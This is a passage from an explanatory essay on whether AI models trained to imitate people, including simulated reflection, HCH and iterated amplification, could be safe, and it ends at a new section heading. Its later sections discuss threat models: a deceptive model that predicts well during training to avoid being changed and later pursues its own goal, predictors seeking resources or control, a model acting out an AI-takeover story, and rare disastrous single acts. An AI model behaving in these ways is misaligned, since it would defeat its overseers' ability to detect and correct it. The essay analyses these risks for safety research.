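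A simpler calculation works even if Alice is inconsistent and no model matches her exactly. Let pₜ be the probabilities of her next thought at step t and qₜ the model's, both given the question and the steps so far. Let δ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(pₜ‖qₜ) over the steps in chains that Alice produces.

The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the divergences add up. With P and Q for the probabilities that Alice and the model give to whole chains,

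KL(P‖Q) = Σ E[KL(pₜ‖qₜ)] = Tδ

where E is the average over Alice's chains. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation distance between P and Q to the square root of half this divergence:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(Tδ/2)

This distance is also the most that the probability of any outcome, such as a decision to build the stadium, can differ between Alice and the model. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the same reasoning to bound how far a model's long texts can differ from human ones.

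Suppose δ is 0.0001, which is about the error of a model that gives a 50.7% probability to a thought Alice has half the time. The bound is 0.07 after 100 steps and 0.22 after 1,000. If Alice has a 70% chance of deciding to build, the model's chance after 1,000 steps could be anywhere from 48% to 92%. After 20,000 steps the bound reaches 1, which gives no information because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For the bound to be 0.22 after 20,000 steps, δ would have to be 20 times smaller.

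The real difference may be well below the bound. If Alice always had the same thought in the same situation and the model departed from it 0.01% of the time, δ would again be 0.0001, but the chance of at least one departure in 1,000 steps would be only 9.5%.

But δ may be far larger than 0.0001 for real people. Nobody can measure δ directly, but the worse of two models must have a δ at least as large as the difference between their log losses. For new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, Llama's average loss was 0.14 higher than Centaur's, so Llama's δ was at least 0.14. At that rate, the bound gives no information after 15 choices.

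The bound also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the ones used to measure δ. If Alice's records are all about town planning, the bound doesn't apply to a question about euthanasia. The records must also include chains as long as the one the model will produce, and show her actual steps of thought, many of which she never writes down. HCH, an imagined process in which a person consults copies of themselves, would use many short judgements instead of one long chain, which may make suitable records easier to collect. A bound of 0.22 is of little use for rare harmful acts, which need a different kind of guarantee.

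### When a model takes its own words as evidence

A model can also go wrong despite having no error on the recorded data, if the person it imitates used information that the data leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew. In these records, a prize follows every choice.

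When the model then has to choose for itself, it picks each box half the time, as the expert did. But it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, so it predicts a prize with certainty when the correct probability is 50%. If the model also generated the results, its records of choices and prizes would look exactly like the expert's, so the bound on whole chains wouldn't reveal the problem.

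Something similar could happen when a model simulates Alice. Suppose she writes "the last stadium lost money" only after checking the accounts. A model without the accounts may write the same sentence because she has often written it, and then reason as if someone had checked. The same mistake may partly explain why the citizens GPT-6 Sol played in the Korean nuclear-power simulation gave so much weight to arguments labelled as their own, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

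Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's own choices as interventions. If "do" marks a choice the model made itself, then

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2

and opening the box no longer counts as evidence of what is in it. The model can still learn from the result when it sees the prize or the frog. To use this method, it needs to know what caused the expert's choices. The problem doesn't arise if the model can see everything that influenced the expert, or if the rest of its input reveals the missing information. A model that only reflects, without looking anything up, never gets to see what is in the box.

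### Drift in long texts

Braverman and colleagues found that language models become less predictable as they write. When it predicted human text, the OpenAI model GPT-2 (2019) was in effect choosing among 23.7 plausible next words, but this figure rose to 61.2 in its own long texts. A later study, *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), found that the accumulated error in generated text grew almost as fast as the square of the text's length, and that the usual measure of next-word prediction didn't reveal this.

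Newer base models show the same drift. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave models with up to about 70 billion weights the start of a human text and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The continuations became steadily less predictable, whereas human text stays about equally predictable throughout. Large models drifted almost as much as small ones on encyclopedia articles and stories, though computer code improved faster with size. At a typical rate of improvement for prose, reducing the drift tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

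Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally produces something it saw only once in training, and that this makes the text that follows go wrong. Post-training makes assistants more predictable, which lets them write long, coherent texts. But it also raises their log loss on human text, so it replaces one kind of imitation error with another.

### Drift in long conversations

Models' stated opinions can also change as their context grows. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its views on political issues. When models did their own research, the changes were mostly smaller,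 ranging from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. In the persuasion experiments, the models' stated views shifted mostly in the early rounds, which looks more like persuasion than small errors building up. But their actions, such as which tool they chose for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on.

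In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model tended towards its own style of conversation, whatever the topic. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 stayed argumentative. They also describe an earlier Anthropic finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with few words.

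Ko and Geiping's main measure of how distinct the models' endings are is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's endings, and they treat any score above 1 as a sign that the endings are distinct. But the score can't fall below 1, and two identical sets of endings would score 2. Half of the eight models scored below 2. The differences in style, and the similar endings when Ko and Geiping repeated some conversations, are better evidence of distinct endings.

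The models' opinions didn't become steadily more extreme. When they had no side to defend, each settled at its own level of support. This makes runaway extremism less of a worry, but a simulation of Alice would still be poor if it settled at the underlying model's usual opinion instead of hers.

### How far people drift

People's opinions also drift as they reflect. Many members of the Korean panel changed their answers, and Alice's view of the stadium might depend on which friend she talked to. A faithful simulation of her should change its answer about as often as she does, and for similar reasons. The steady predictability of human text doesn't show how stable people's opinions are, because someone can change sides in ordinary prose.

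None of the conversation studies above had people do the same task. A fair comparison would give people and their simulations the same question, reading and time, and record their views along the way. Taking notes, sleeping and returning to the original question can help people recover from mistakes, so the comparison should allow these and give the simulations some equivalent. For conversations between copies of a model, the closest human comparison might be two like-minded people who have to keep talking after running out of things to say.

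Researchers can't send Alice through the same week twice, because she would remember the first one. They could instead take many people who start with similar views, assign them at random to different reading orders or discussion partners, and measure how much their conclusions vary. That variation would serve the same purpose as retest agreement for short answers.

If simulations of Alice drift in random directions, averaging many of them will cancel much of the error, as averaging the psychologists' ratings did for Goldberg. Averaging won't help if they all drift towards the same conclusion. Researchers could check for shared drift by running the simulation on several underlying models while keeping Alice's information the same. If the conclusion changes, at least some of the drift comes from the model.

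## Proposals that use simulated people in place of human reflection

### A goal defined by what a person would conclude

Nobody knows how to write down everything a person values, but it may be possible to write down a procedure for finding out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach *indirect normativity*. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make it precise enough to serve as an AI's goal. In his procedure, a detailed model of a person's brain is placed in an imagined environment with very powerful computers and a very long time to think. The AI's goal is whatever the simulated person finally decides on.

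Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, from a website that carries many of Christiano's essays, gives a compact version, which for Alice would be

U(w) = how good Alice would judge world w to be after ideal reflection.

This is her considered judgement written as a mathematical function. The AI would then choose the action with the highest expected U.

The definition is exact even though nobody can calculate its result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Mathematicians can still estimate n, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in 8.8 × 10²⁹ of those numbers is prime, but no similar theorem exists for estimating what Alice would conclude.

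Christiano answers that the AI only has to reason about the simulation's likely result, as we can, perhaps by observing people or asking them, and doesn't have to run it. It also doesn't need to be certain. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to Alice concluding that the stadium is a good idea, with a utility of 1, and 40% to her concluding that it is a serious mistake, with a utility of −3. The expected utility is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the AI doesn't build the stadium, even though it thinks she would probably approve. If it overconfidently raised the 60% to 80%, the expected utility would be 0.2 and it would build. The AI therefore needs accurate probabilities, but post-training tends to make models overconfident about people.

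The brain model has to be accurate too. If it drifts away from Alice over centuries of simulated thought, the definition itself refers to someone else's conclusions, and an AI that predicts them perfectly will pursue the wrong goal. The bounds on long chains of thought give little reassurance over such a period.

Christiano presented the proposal as the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, not as an adequate solution. Readers soon found other difficulties. The person has to be wise enough to use the time well, and the AI might consume enormous resources working out what they would decide. The AI might also influence the result if the simulated person tried to predict what it would do, so one reader suggested giving the simulation no outside input. Christiano later had doubts about whether an AI could reason about such an abstract definition, and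 about relying on imagined people so unlike real ones.

### Many short judgements instead of one long one

A later proposal replaces the centuries of thought with a very large number of short judgements. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would with access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

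Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. Suppose a town has to choose between a tram line and a fleet of buses, and each copy of Hugh can work for only an hour. Hugh asks one copy which design costs less and another which is more useful. The copy with the cost question can't settle it in an hour, so he asks two more copies, one about construction and one about running costs. They look up similar projects and answer without further help. The copy who asked them adds up their figures:

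| | Construction | Running costs per year | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | $400 million | $10 million | $700 million |
| Buses | $150 million | $22 million | $810 million |

He reports that the tram is $110 million cheaper. The copy with the usefulness question, who has also consulted others, reports that the tram would carry more passengers but wouldn't stop at the hospital. Hugh weighs the two reports and chooses.

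Nobody had to think for more than an hour, but the copy who added up the costs made a value judgement that Hugh might not notice, by treating a dollar spent in 30 years' time as equal to a dollar spent today. If he had discounted future costs by 5% a year, the buses would have been cheaper, at about $488 million compared with about $554 million for the tram. Christiano and colleagues' own version treats the trade-off between immediate and distant costs as a separate question. A model of Hugh would have to identify when that question is needed.

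To approximate HCH, a model has to reproduce an hour of Hugh's work, in which he answers easy questions, divides hard ones and combines the results. Researchers can record many such hours, but not a thousand years of reflection. The records have to come from people doing this unusual work, because ordinary survey answers contain little about how someone divides a question. Mistakes can still spread from one copy to the next unless the copies check the answers they receive.

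### What the division of labour assumes

HCH can only solve problems that people can break into parts small enough for someone to solve quickly without seeing the whole problem. A commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano what HCH could achieve with ten levels of people, each with a day to think and ten questions to ask. That comes to about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that they could go from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, if they could also refer to material without reading all of it. He acknowledged that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

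Dividing a question among copies could work in favourable cases, such as some mathematical problems. Another reader imagines Hugh trying to prove a conjecture. He can't prove it, but he sees that it would follow from three simpler statements, so he gives each to a copy of himself, who may divide it again. This works because Hugh can use a proved statement without knowing how the copy found the proof. He may not be able to use a copy's conclusion about whether a friend is trustworthy so easily, because he might need the many small impressions behind it.

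The definition of HCH can also have more than one solution. Suppose Hugh passes a question on unchanged and repeats the machine's answer. Then "yes" and "no" both satisfy the definition, which only requires the machine's answer to match Hugh's. Each such solution is called a *fixed point*. The reader who asked about the ten levels worried about worse examples, such as a message so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it. That message would also satisfy the definition, because Hugh would repeat it.

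Christiano conceded that HCH isn't uniquely defined when chains of questions can go on forever, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions. Limiting the number of levels would remove the ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom would have to answer unaided, and their answers would fix the answers of those above them, up to the top. But a persuasive message could still spread if a copy at the bottom came up with it.

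### Training a model to imitate the assisted person

Nobody can hire a billion copies of Hugh. Christiano and colleagues propose *iterated amplification*, in which a model X learns to imitate Hugh while he has several copies of X to help him. At first X answers at random, so Hugh can only answer easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers. Hugh can then divide slightly harder questions into easy ones and give them to X. From the results, X learns to produce in a single step what Hugh and its own earlier copies produced together. In symbols,

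Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify(Hugh, Xₙ)

where Amplify stands for Hugh working with copies of the current model. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree, although in practice the training runs continuously.

To save Hugh's time, another model learns to predict which questions he asks and how he combines the answers, then stands in for him in most of the training. It has to keep learning from Hugh because he may respond differently as X's answers improve, much as the learner in DAgger needs repeated corrections from the expert. The training questions also have to cover every kind of subquestion that might come up, or X will face a distribution shift within its own tree of subquestions.

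Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational puzzles. In one, the model has to work out where one of 64 items ends up after the same shuffle is repeated a number of times, such as 40. It can divide this into two questions, where the item is after 20 shuffles and where another 20 would take it from there. The method learned the puzzles almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers.

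A short program took Hugh's place in these experiments, so they don't test whether people can divide real problems or whether a model can learn how people do it. They support the narrower claim that learning to divide a problem can take much less data than learning to solve it.

The finished model, X, no longer contains the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect it to learn its own ways of reaching the answers, often by treating a problem as a whole. This makes X more efficient, but it also means X imitates Hugh and his copies without necessarily simulating them. On a new kind of question, X might rely on a shortcut that no longer works, even where the tree would reach the right answer.

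### Simulated researchers

A more direct idea is to have a model imitate the researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, and let the imitations solve it. If the imitations are accurate and work as the researchers normally do, instead of in an artificial arrangement like HCH, they should do about as well as the real researchers would. They might also have much more time, because a computer could run them faster.

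John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considers simulating researchers the best of the simple proposals, but warns that people confuse it with predicting what researchers will write. A simulation would run detailed copies of their minds in a stable environment where they could work undisturbed. But people usually imagine asking a language model for a text from the future, such as a post that Wentworth will publish in 2050.

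Such a post is only useful if it contains new ideas, so the model has to go far beyond its training data. But a model that does this too well might predict that AI systems will have taken over by 2050. It would then produce what one of those systems would write under Wentworth's name, possibly to bring the takeover about. A post from next year would be safer to ask for, but it would contain fewer new ideas.

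Telling the model that no takeover happened may not help. If it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to researchers solving the problem in time, and a nine-in-a-million chance to a nuclear war or an asteroid ending AI development first, then the researchers succeed in only one in ten of the futures without a takeover. Wentworth therefore expects the approach to add little unless people are already fairly close to a solution. Researchers might be able to edit a model's internal workings so that it represents an undisturbed research environment directly, but Wentworth didn't think the available editing methods were reliable enough.

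A reader suggested a version that stays in the present. The simulated researcher works for a while, writes notes and then wakes up again at the same date with no memory except the notes. The model never has to predict 2050, and its developers can occasionally check its predictions by giving the notes to the real researcher. This splits a career into many short sessions, much as HCH splits up a long reflection. But the researcher would lose any understanding that didn't fit into the notes, and a takeover within the simulated session would remain possible, though much less likely.

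### When the model copies the wrong thing

*Against mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays on Arbital, examines the simplest imitator, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. This design is appealing because the copycat should never do anything its user wouldn't do.

Christiano's counterexample is a robot that learns from a person how to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can knock them over just as the person does.

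If the robot always fails, it matches the person 5% of the time, whereas if it always succeeds, it never matches, because the person never takes ten seconds. The best imitation by this measure is to fail every time. Log loss would give the same result if we gave the robot a tiny fixed chance of a fast success to keep the loss finite. Any probability of a slow success would be wasted, because the person's records contain none. Total variation distance doesn't solve the problem either, because it is 0.95 whether the robot always fails or succeeds slowly 95% of the time.

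Reasoning could go wrong in the same way. Suppose Alice usually finds the error in a budget, but sometimes just remarks that it looks a bit optimistic. A model that can't find the error may match her past responses best by always making that remark. Wu and colleagues found that training on people's replies mostly teaches a model their style, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

Rewarding the robot for stacking the blocks might lead it to do things that no person would do, because it would be optimising for a result. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes instead that the person perform the task in a way the machine can copy. The person, Hugh, always completes the task and tries to look like the machine, Arthur. Arthur tries to look like Hugh, and an AI called Eva guesses which of them she is watching. In the blocks example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds, and Arthur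 would have to stop failing, because Hugh never fails and Eva would notice the difference.

This can only teach Arthur what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, neither can imitate the other, even though both can move. Eva also has to be able to recognise failure, and Hugh has to understand how she tells him and Arthur apart. Christiano expected the resulting system to be weaker than either of them, so it would need something like iterated amplification to improve further. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests that researchers often already meet their systems halfway when they choose which tasks to demonstrate.

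Applied to reflection, meeting halfway would mean that Alice reasons in small written steps that the model can follow. She might leave out hunches she can't put into words, so the model would imitate a more limited version of her.

### Combining imperfect copies

In 2018, Yudkowsky challenged Christiano to explain what happens when an amplified system combines many imperfect copies of a person. Yudkowsky did see an advantage in exact imitation. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would be no more likely than the programmer to write code that sends those signals.

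Yudkowsky worried that this advantage could disappear quickly once the copy is inexact, depending on the kind of error. He would still largely trust a copy that was just like Christiano but slightly less intelligent. But if all we know is that people can't tell the copy from Christiano, it could differ from him in any way that people can't detect.

Small differences between a copy and the real person can matter more in a large system. Yudkowsky imagined copies exchanging a quadrillion messages, with a billion places where a bad message could corrupt the final answer. That is one message in a million. If researchers compared a million randomly chosen messages with what the real person would have written, the sample would have about a 37% chance of including none from those places. Even if it included one, the copy might write a bad message there only rarely. A model could therefore score very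 well on average and still corrupt the final answer.

Yudkowsky also argued that good people don't necessarily make a good system. In Christiano's scheme, each copy might work for a single day without knowing the overall purpose. Suppose the copies can learn algebra in a day, but the system invents a method that nobody can understand without calculus. The copies couldn't tell whether the method was being used for good or for harm, so their good intentions wouldn't prevent the harm. Yudkowsky doubted that they would reach such a method at all, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program.

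Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought perfect imitation implausible, and he accepted that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole. He hoped to start with weak systems that weren't pursuing harmful ends, and to combine them only in ways that made them more capable without introducing such ends. The weak systems' mistakes could then make the combined system incompetent but not dangerous. More capable systems would inspect the reasoning of weaker ones, and separate methods would look for situations where a model was likely to behave badly.

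This makes the approach rely much less on imitation and more on inspection, and Christiano said that he would largely give up hope if either the inspection or the search for bad behaviour proved impossible. He thought that he and Yudkowsky could settle their disagreement about dividing intellectual work through experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results.

Yudkowsky also thought that only extremely powerful AI could copy people well enough for the copies to stay intelligent and good, even in a huge bureaucracy. A later critic argued that progress in language models had made this view much less plausible. Current models can hold intelligent and considerate conversations, but that doesn't make them close copies of any particular trustworthy person. The Columbia twins were poor at predicting how individuals would answer new questions.

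### Copying a person together with an adviser

Cole Wyeth's 2025 proposal, developed with Abram Demski, also relies on imitation, but the extra ability comes from AI advisers rather than from copies working together, as in iterated amplification. A person, the *principal*, works with an AI adviser that is slightly more intelligent. A strict protocol limits the adviser to help that the principal can safely accept, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Researchers record what the pair does and train a model to imitate it. The model becomes the next principal and gets a slightly more intelligent adviser, and the process repeats.

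Wyeth conceded that the plan can't be fully carried out yet because imitation learning isn't faithful enough and the resulting models wouldn't handle unfamiliar situations well enough. Errors could accumulate because each new principal is a copy of a pair that already contains a copy. If the model lost a little of the original person's caution in every round, the tenth principal might accept advice that the person would have rejected.

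Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, objected that imitation captures a person at one moment but not how they learn over weeks and months. His example was AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. A model could learn from records of AlphaZero's progress up to grandmaster level, but Byrnes was confident that it couldn't improve beyond that level without further training. If researchers let a model of a person go on learning by some other method, it might become more capable, but it would no longer be purely an imitation and could lose the values it had copied.

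Wyeth replied that a sufficiently good imitation of a human should also learn as humans do, and that future methods might achieve this without a different training objective. This seems possible in principle, but a faithful model's opinions would also have to change as the person's would while learning. Models already have trouble predicting how new information changes people's opinions over a single conversation.

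Wyeth now doubts that the plan would work as it stands, for a reason unrelated to imitation. A language model can absorb the results of a lot of computation during training, which makes it hard to ensure that an adviser is only slightly more capable than its principal.

### The fidelity each proposal needs

| Proposal | What a model has to reproduce | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect normativity | A person's conclusions after very long reflection, or accurate probabilities for them | There are no records of such conclusions, and models' stated views can change within ten rounds of debate |
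| HCH and iterated amplification | Short judgements, including how a person divides questions and combines answers | Centaur predicts many short choices well when it has the person's earlier ones; in the puzzles of Christiano and colleagues, a program replaced the person |
| Simulated researchers | Original research, including what the researchers learn along the way | Simulated citizens reached a different majority from a real panel after a much shorter deliberation |
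| Copycat | The aspects of behaviour that matter, even when the model can't match the rest | Training twins to sound more like people made them worse at predicting who would like whom |
| Meeting halfway | Behaviour that the person has adapted to the model's abilities | Small models that copied R1's written steps became more accurate, but their effort matched people's less closely |
| Wyeth's proposal | A person working with an adviser, through repeated rounds of copying | Wyeth considers current imitation learning too unfaithful to carry it out fully |

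## Whether a good imitation of a human would be safe

Most of these proposals assume that an accurate copy of a trustworthy person would be about as safe as the person. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrow version of this idea. They argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument has three premises:

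1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did.
2. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one.
3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.

The argument depends on what training rewards. Training a chess program to win can reward moves no person would play, whereas training an imitator penalises it for giving probability to things people don't do. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to explain carefully how training could miss such a safe target so badly, and they reply to six attempted explanations.

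The third premise isn't true of current models, as the digital twins showed. But it isn't dangerous for a twin to state exactly how many countries Africa has. The six objections are meant to show that an imitator could go wrong in a much more harmful way.

### A goal-seeker that passes for an imitator

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a good imitator has to learn something like planning. Krueger's example is a person who plans only so far ahead and a model that learns to plan without that limit. Similarly, suppose Alice looks for a cheap builder but always stops after three quotes. "Find the cheapest builder" is a simpler rule than "look for a cheap builder the way Alice does", and training may favour simple rules. A model that learned the simpler rule might do things Alice never would to get a lower price.

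Cohen and Hutter reply that the simpler rule doesn't fit the records, because Alice stopped after three quotes. A planner with no limits would seize any resources that helped, and nobody's records show that behaviour. A system intelligent enough to take over the world should be able to tell unlimited planning from human planning. Even if Alice's choices were optimal in a few kinds of case, a model that optimised in those cases and imitated her elsewhere would be more complicated than one that always imitated her.

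Cohen had already made part of this reply in the comments on an earlier post, *Just Imitate Humans?*. Krueger thought it a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive. Neural networks often seem to learn a general rule first and its exceptions later, so a network might plan without limits before it learned the limits on Alice's planning. During ordinary imitation training, though, nobody carries out the model's predictions. The danger would arise mainly if developers stopped training too early, or if the data never showed where Alice's limits were.

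Another objection adapts a 2019 argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about deception. A model might have a goal of its own and predict people well only because it expects that training would otherwise change it. After training, it would pursue that goal. During training, it would predict people as well as a real imitator does, so log loss couldn't distinguish the two.

Cohen and Hutter give two main answers. First, the model would have to represent itself as running on a computer on Earth, with outputs that change its weights during training and affect the world later. Predicting what Alice will say requires no such representation. Second, some part of the network must work out what Alice would do, so during training the goal-seeking part only has to approve the result. They argue that this takes no intelligence, so training should replace that part with something more useful.

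They admit that the second answer isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. The first answer seems weaker for models trained on recent text, which contains many descriptions of how developers train language models. But Hubinger and colleagues wrote about systems that learn from rewards, and argued only that such deception could happen. How likely it is in a pure imitator remains open.

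### Predictions that influence the world

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a predictor is not safe simply because it only predicts, since even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. If part of a model directs the model's attention so as to make its predictions accurate, that part might conclude that they would be even more accurate if it controlled all the world's resources.

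Cohen and Hutter answer that this part of the model has only ever affected a computation that ends when the model outputs its prediction, so the simplest theory of what its choices do covers only that computation. The model needs a lot of information about the world to predict people, but it doesn't need a theory of how its own internal steps change the world.

Yudkowsky later added that a model able to simulate someone planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. If a model simulates Alice working out how to order computers by email, it produces the text of the emails but doesn't send them. It also needs to plan only as well as Alice, who is ordinary and slightly lazy in her planning, rather than as well as possible. The first part of this reply fails once developers connect the model to an email account, and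 safety then depends on whether Alice would have written those emails.

The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that starts treating its own recent outputs as the opening of a story about an AI takeover, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if someone arranged it. They also point out that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of one would describe a takeover without a workable plan. A model with access to real computer systems could still do lesser damage while acting out the story.

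The remaining objection, from Christiano, concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many of these universes will contain beings with preferences, who have an incentive to influence the predictor. They could produce data that match the human records perfectly, then insert a false prediction when it would give them power over our world.

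Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world, and the right place in it, from all the worlds they might want to influence. A program that makes the same choice directly needs all the same information except the description of the beings, so it should be shorter. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. If describing the beings took 30 bits, the direct program would have about a billion times as much weight, and data that both programs predict equally well would never change that ratio.

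Christiano thinks it is possible, but not likely, that the objection is correct for real systems. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* also questions whether the beings could simulate the ideal predictor, since no program can compute it. A reply to that post says they would only need a method more efficient than the predictor they want to influence. It is unclear how much of this applies to a neural network.

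### People with extraordinary power

One critic accepts Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but objects to the first premise. No human has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. An imitation that ran a thousand times faster than a person, or as a million copies, might be able to. Its training data would show only how people behave with ordinary amounts of power, much as the sentencing records showed only what the judge did for minor offences.

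The claim about extinction holds up better, since almost nobody wants their own family and friends to die. But the argument doesn't cover tyranny, because a ruler can oppress everyone without killing everyone. "Very few" people also leaves some exceptions, and a model trained on everybody's writing could imitate them too, so it matters whom the developers choose as the target. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested recording a group of happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions.

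Even well-chosen people may not be safe in extreme circumstances. Dai points out in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that machine-learning systems often fail under distribution shift, and sees no reason why human values should be different. AI systems could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. Nobody's moral instincts developed in response to cases like the one Dai imagines, in which someone discovers that a computer game has evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player must then decide whether it is all right to save the game and shut it down with no intention of resuming it.

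A perfect imitation would fail wherever the person fails, so more accuracy wouldn't fix those failures. Giving imitations less power would help, and the critic thinks they would be safe mainly because they wouldn't be very powerful. But Cohen asked in a post whether many fast imitations could prevent anyone from building a more dangerous AI, and doing so would require a great deal of power.

Dai also doubted that the imitations would be ready in time. He argued that a dangerous system might need less data and computation than a safe imitation, because it could do without most of the detail about human values that the imitation has to capture accurately. Cohen replied that a system trying to take over the world would have to predict how people would respond, which is also hard. Dai granted this for the sake of argument, but answered that predicting people's strategies is still easier than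 modelling their values as well.

### Rare acts and average closeness

Suppose the third premise is true in the sense that a model's behaviour over a whole session is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of Alice's. The model could still have a probability of up to 0.1 of doing something Alice would never do. For example, it could behave exactly like Alice in nine sessions out of ten and do something disastrous in the tenth.

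A much smaller distance may not be enough either. At 0.001, the model could still do A in one session out of a thousand. Over 1,000 independent sessions, it would then have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of doing A at least once. Testing can't easily rule out such rare behaviour. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, developers would need about three million sessions in which the model never does A, and those sessions would have to resemble real use.

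Log loss barely registers such an error. Write P for Alice's probabilities and Q for the model's. If the model does A with probability a and otherwise matches Alice perfectly, then

KL(P‖Q) = −log(1 − a)

which is only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. The divergence in the other direction, KL(Q‖P), is infinite if the model gives any probability at all to something Alice would never do. Ordinary imitation training reduces the first of these, not the second.

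These figures are what average closeness allows, but a model's actual errors may all be harmless. Causing human extinction would probably take a long series of skilful steps, so a random slip is unlikely to do it. This supports Cohen and Hutter's narrow conclusion. But deleting a hospital's records could take a single command, so their argument gives little assurance about harms of that size.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

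An imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, comes with a guarantee about rare acts. It starts with many possible models of Alice and gives more weight to those that predict her choices well. For each act, it takes the *lowest* probability that any of the leading models gives. Here is an invented case in which a builder has sent Alice a bill:

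| | Pay the bill | Dispute it | Empty the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| The imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 80%. In the other 20% of cases, it asks Alice to decide.

If the correct model is among the leading ones, the imitator never chooses an act with a higher probability than Alice would, so anything she would never do has a probability of zero, whatever the other models predict. Acts that are unlikely for her can still become somewhat more likely. If Model 2 is correct, the bill is paid 60% of the time instead of 50%, because the imitator pays it in 50% of cases and Alice pays it in half of the 20% of cases she decides. Such increases can multiply over many steps, and the bound for rare events weakens as the session gets longer.

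Earlier guarantees, including the one for DAgger, assume that the learner can start again after a mistake, like the kart that goes back on the track. This guarantee doesn't need that assumption, so it also applies where a mistake is permanent. In a simulated example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices clearly don't fit their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. It asked for help on about 4% of the steps where a client made a request, which were a minority of all steps.

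The guarantee requires the correct model to be among the candidates from the start. No practical set of candidates is likely to contain an exact model of Alice, and Cohen and colleagues leave the case of a near match to future research. The guarantee also requires the world to respond the same way whether Alice or the imitator chose the act.

Developers must decide how much weight a model needs to count as a leading one. If they set this threshold, α, at a thousandth of the correct model's initial weight, that model has at least a 99.9% chance of staying among the leading ones throughout. But they don't know the initial weight, and a lower threshold means more questions for Alice. She also has to stay available, because the questions become rarer but may never stop. The bound on how much the imitator asks is proportional to 1/α³. For the restaurant example, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the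 models start with equal weight, which is far too large to be useful for a run of 32,768 steps.

### When developers add rewards

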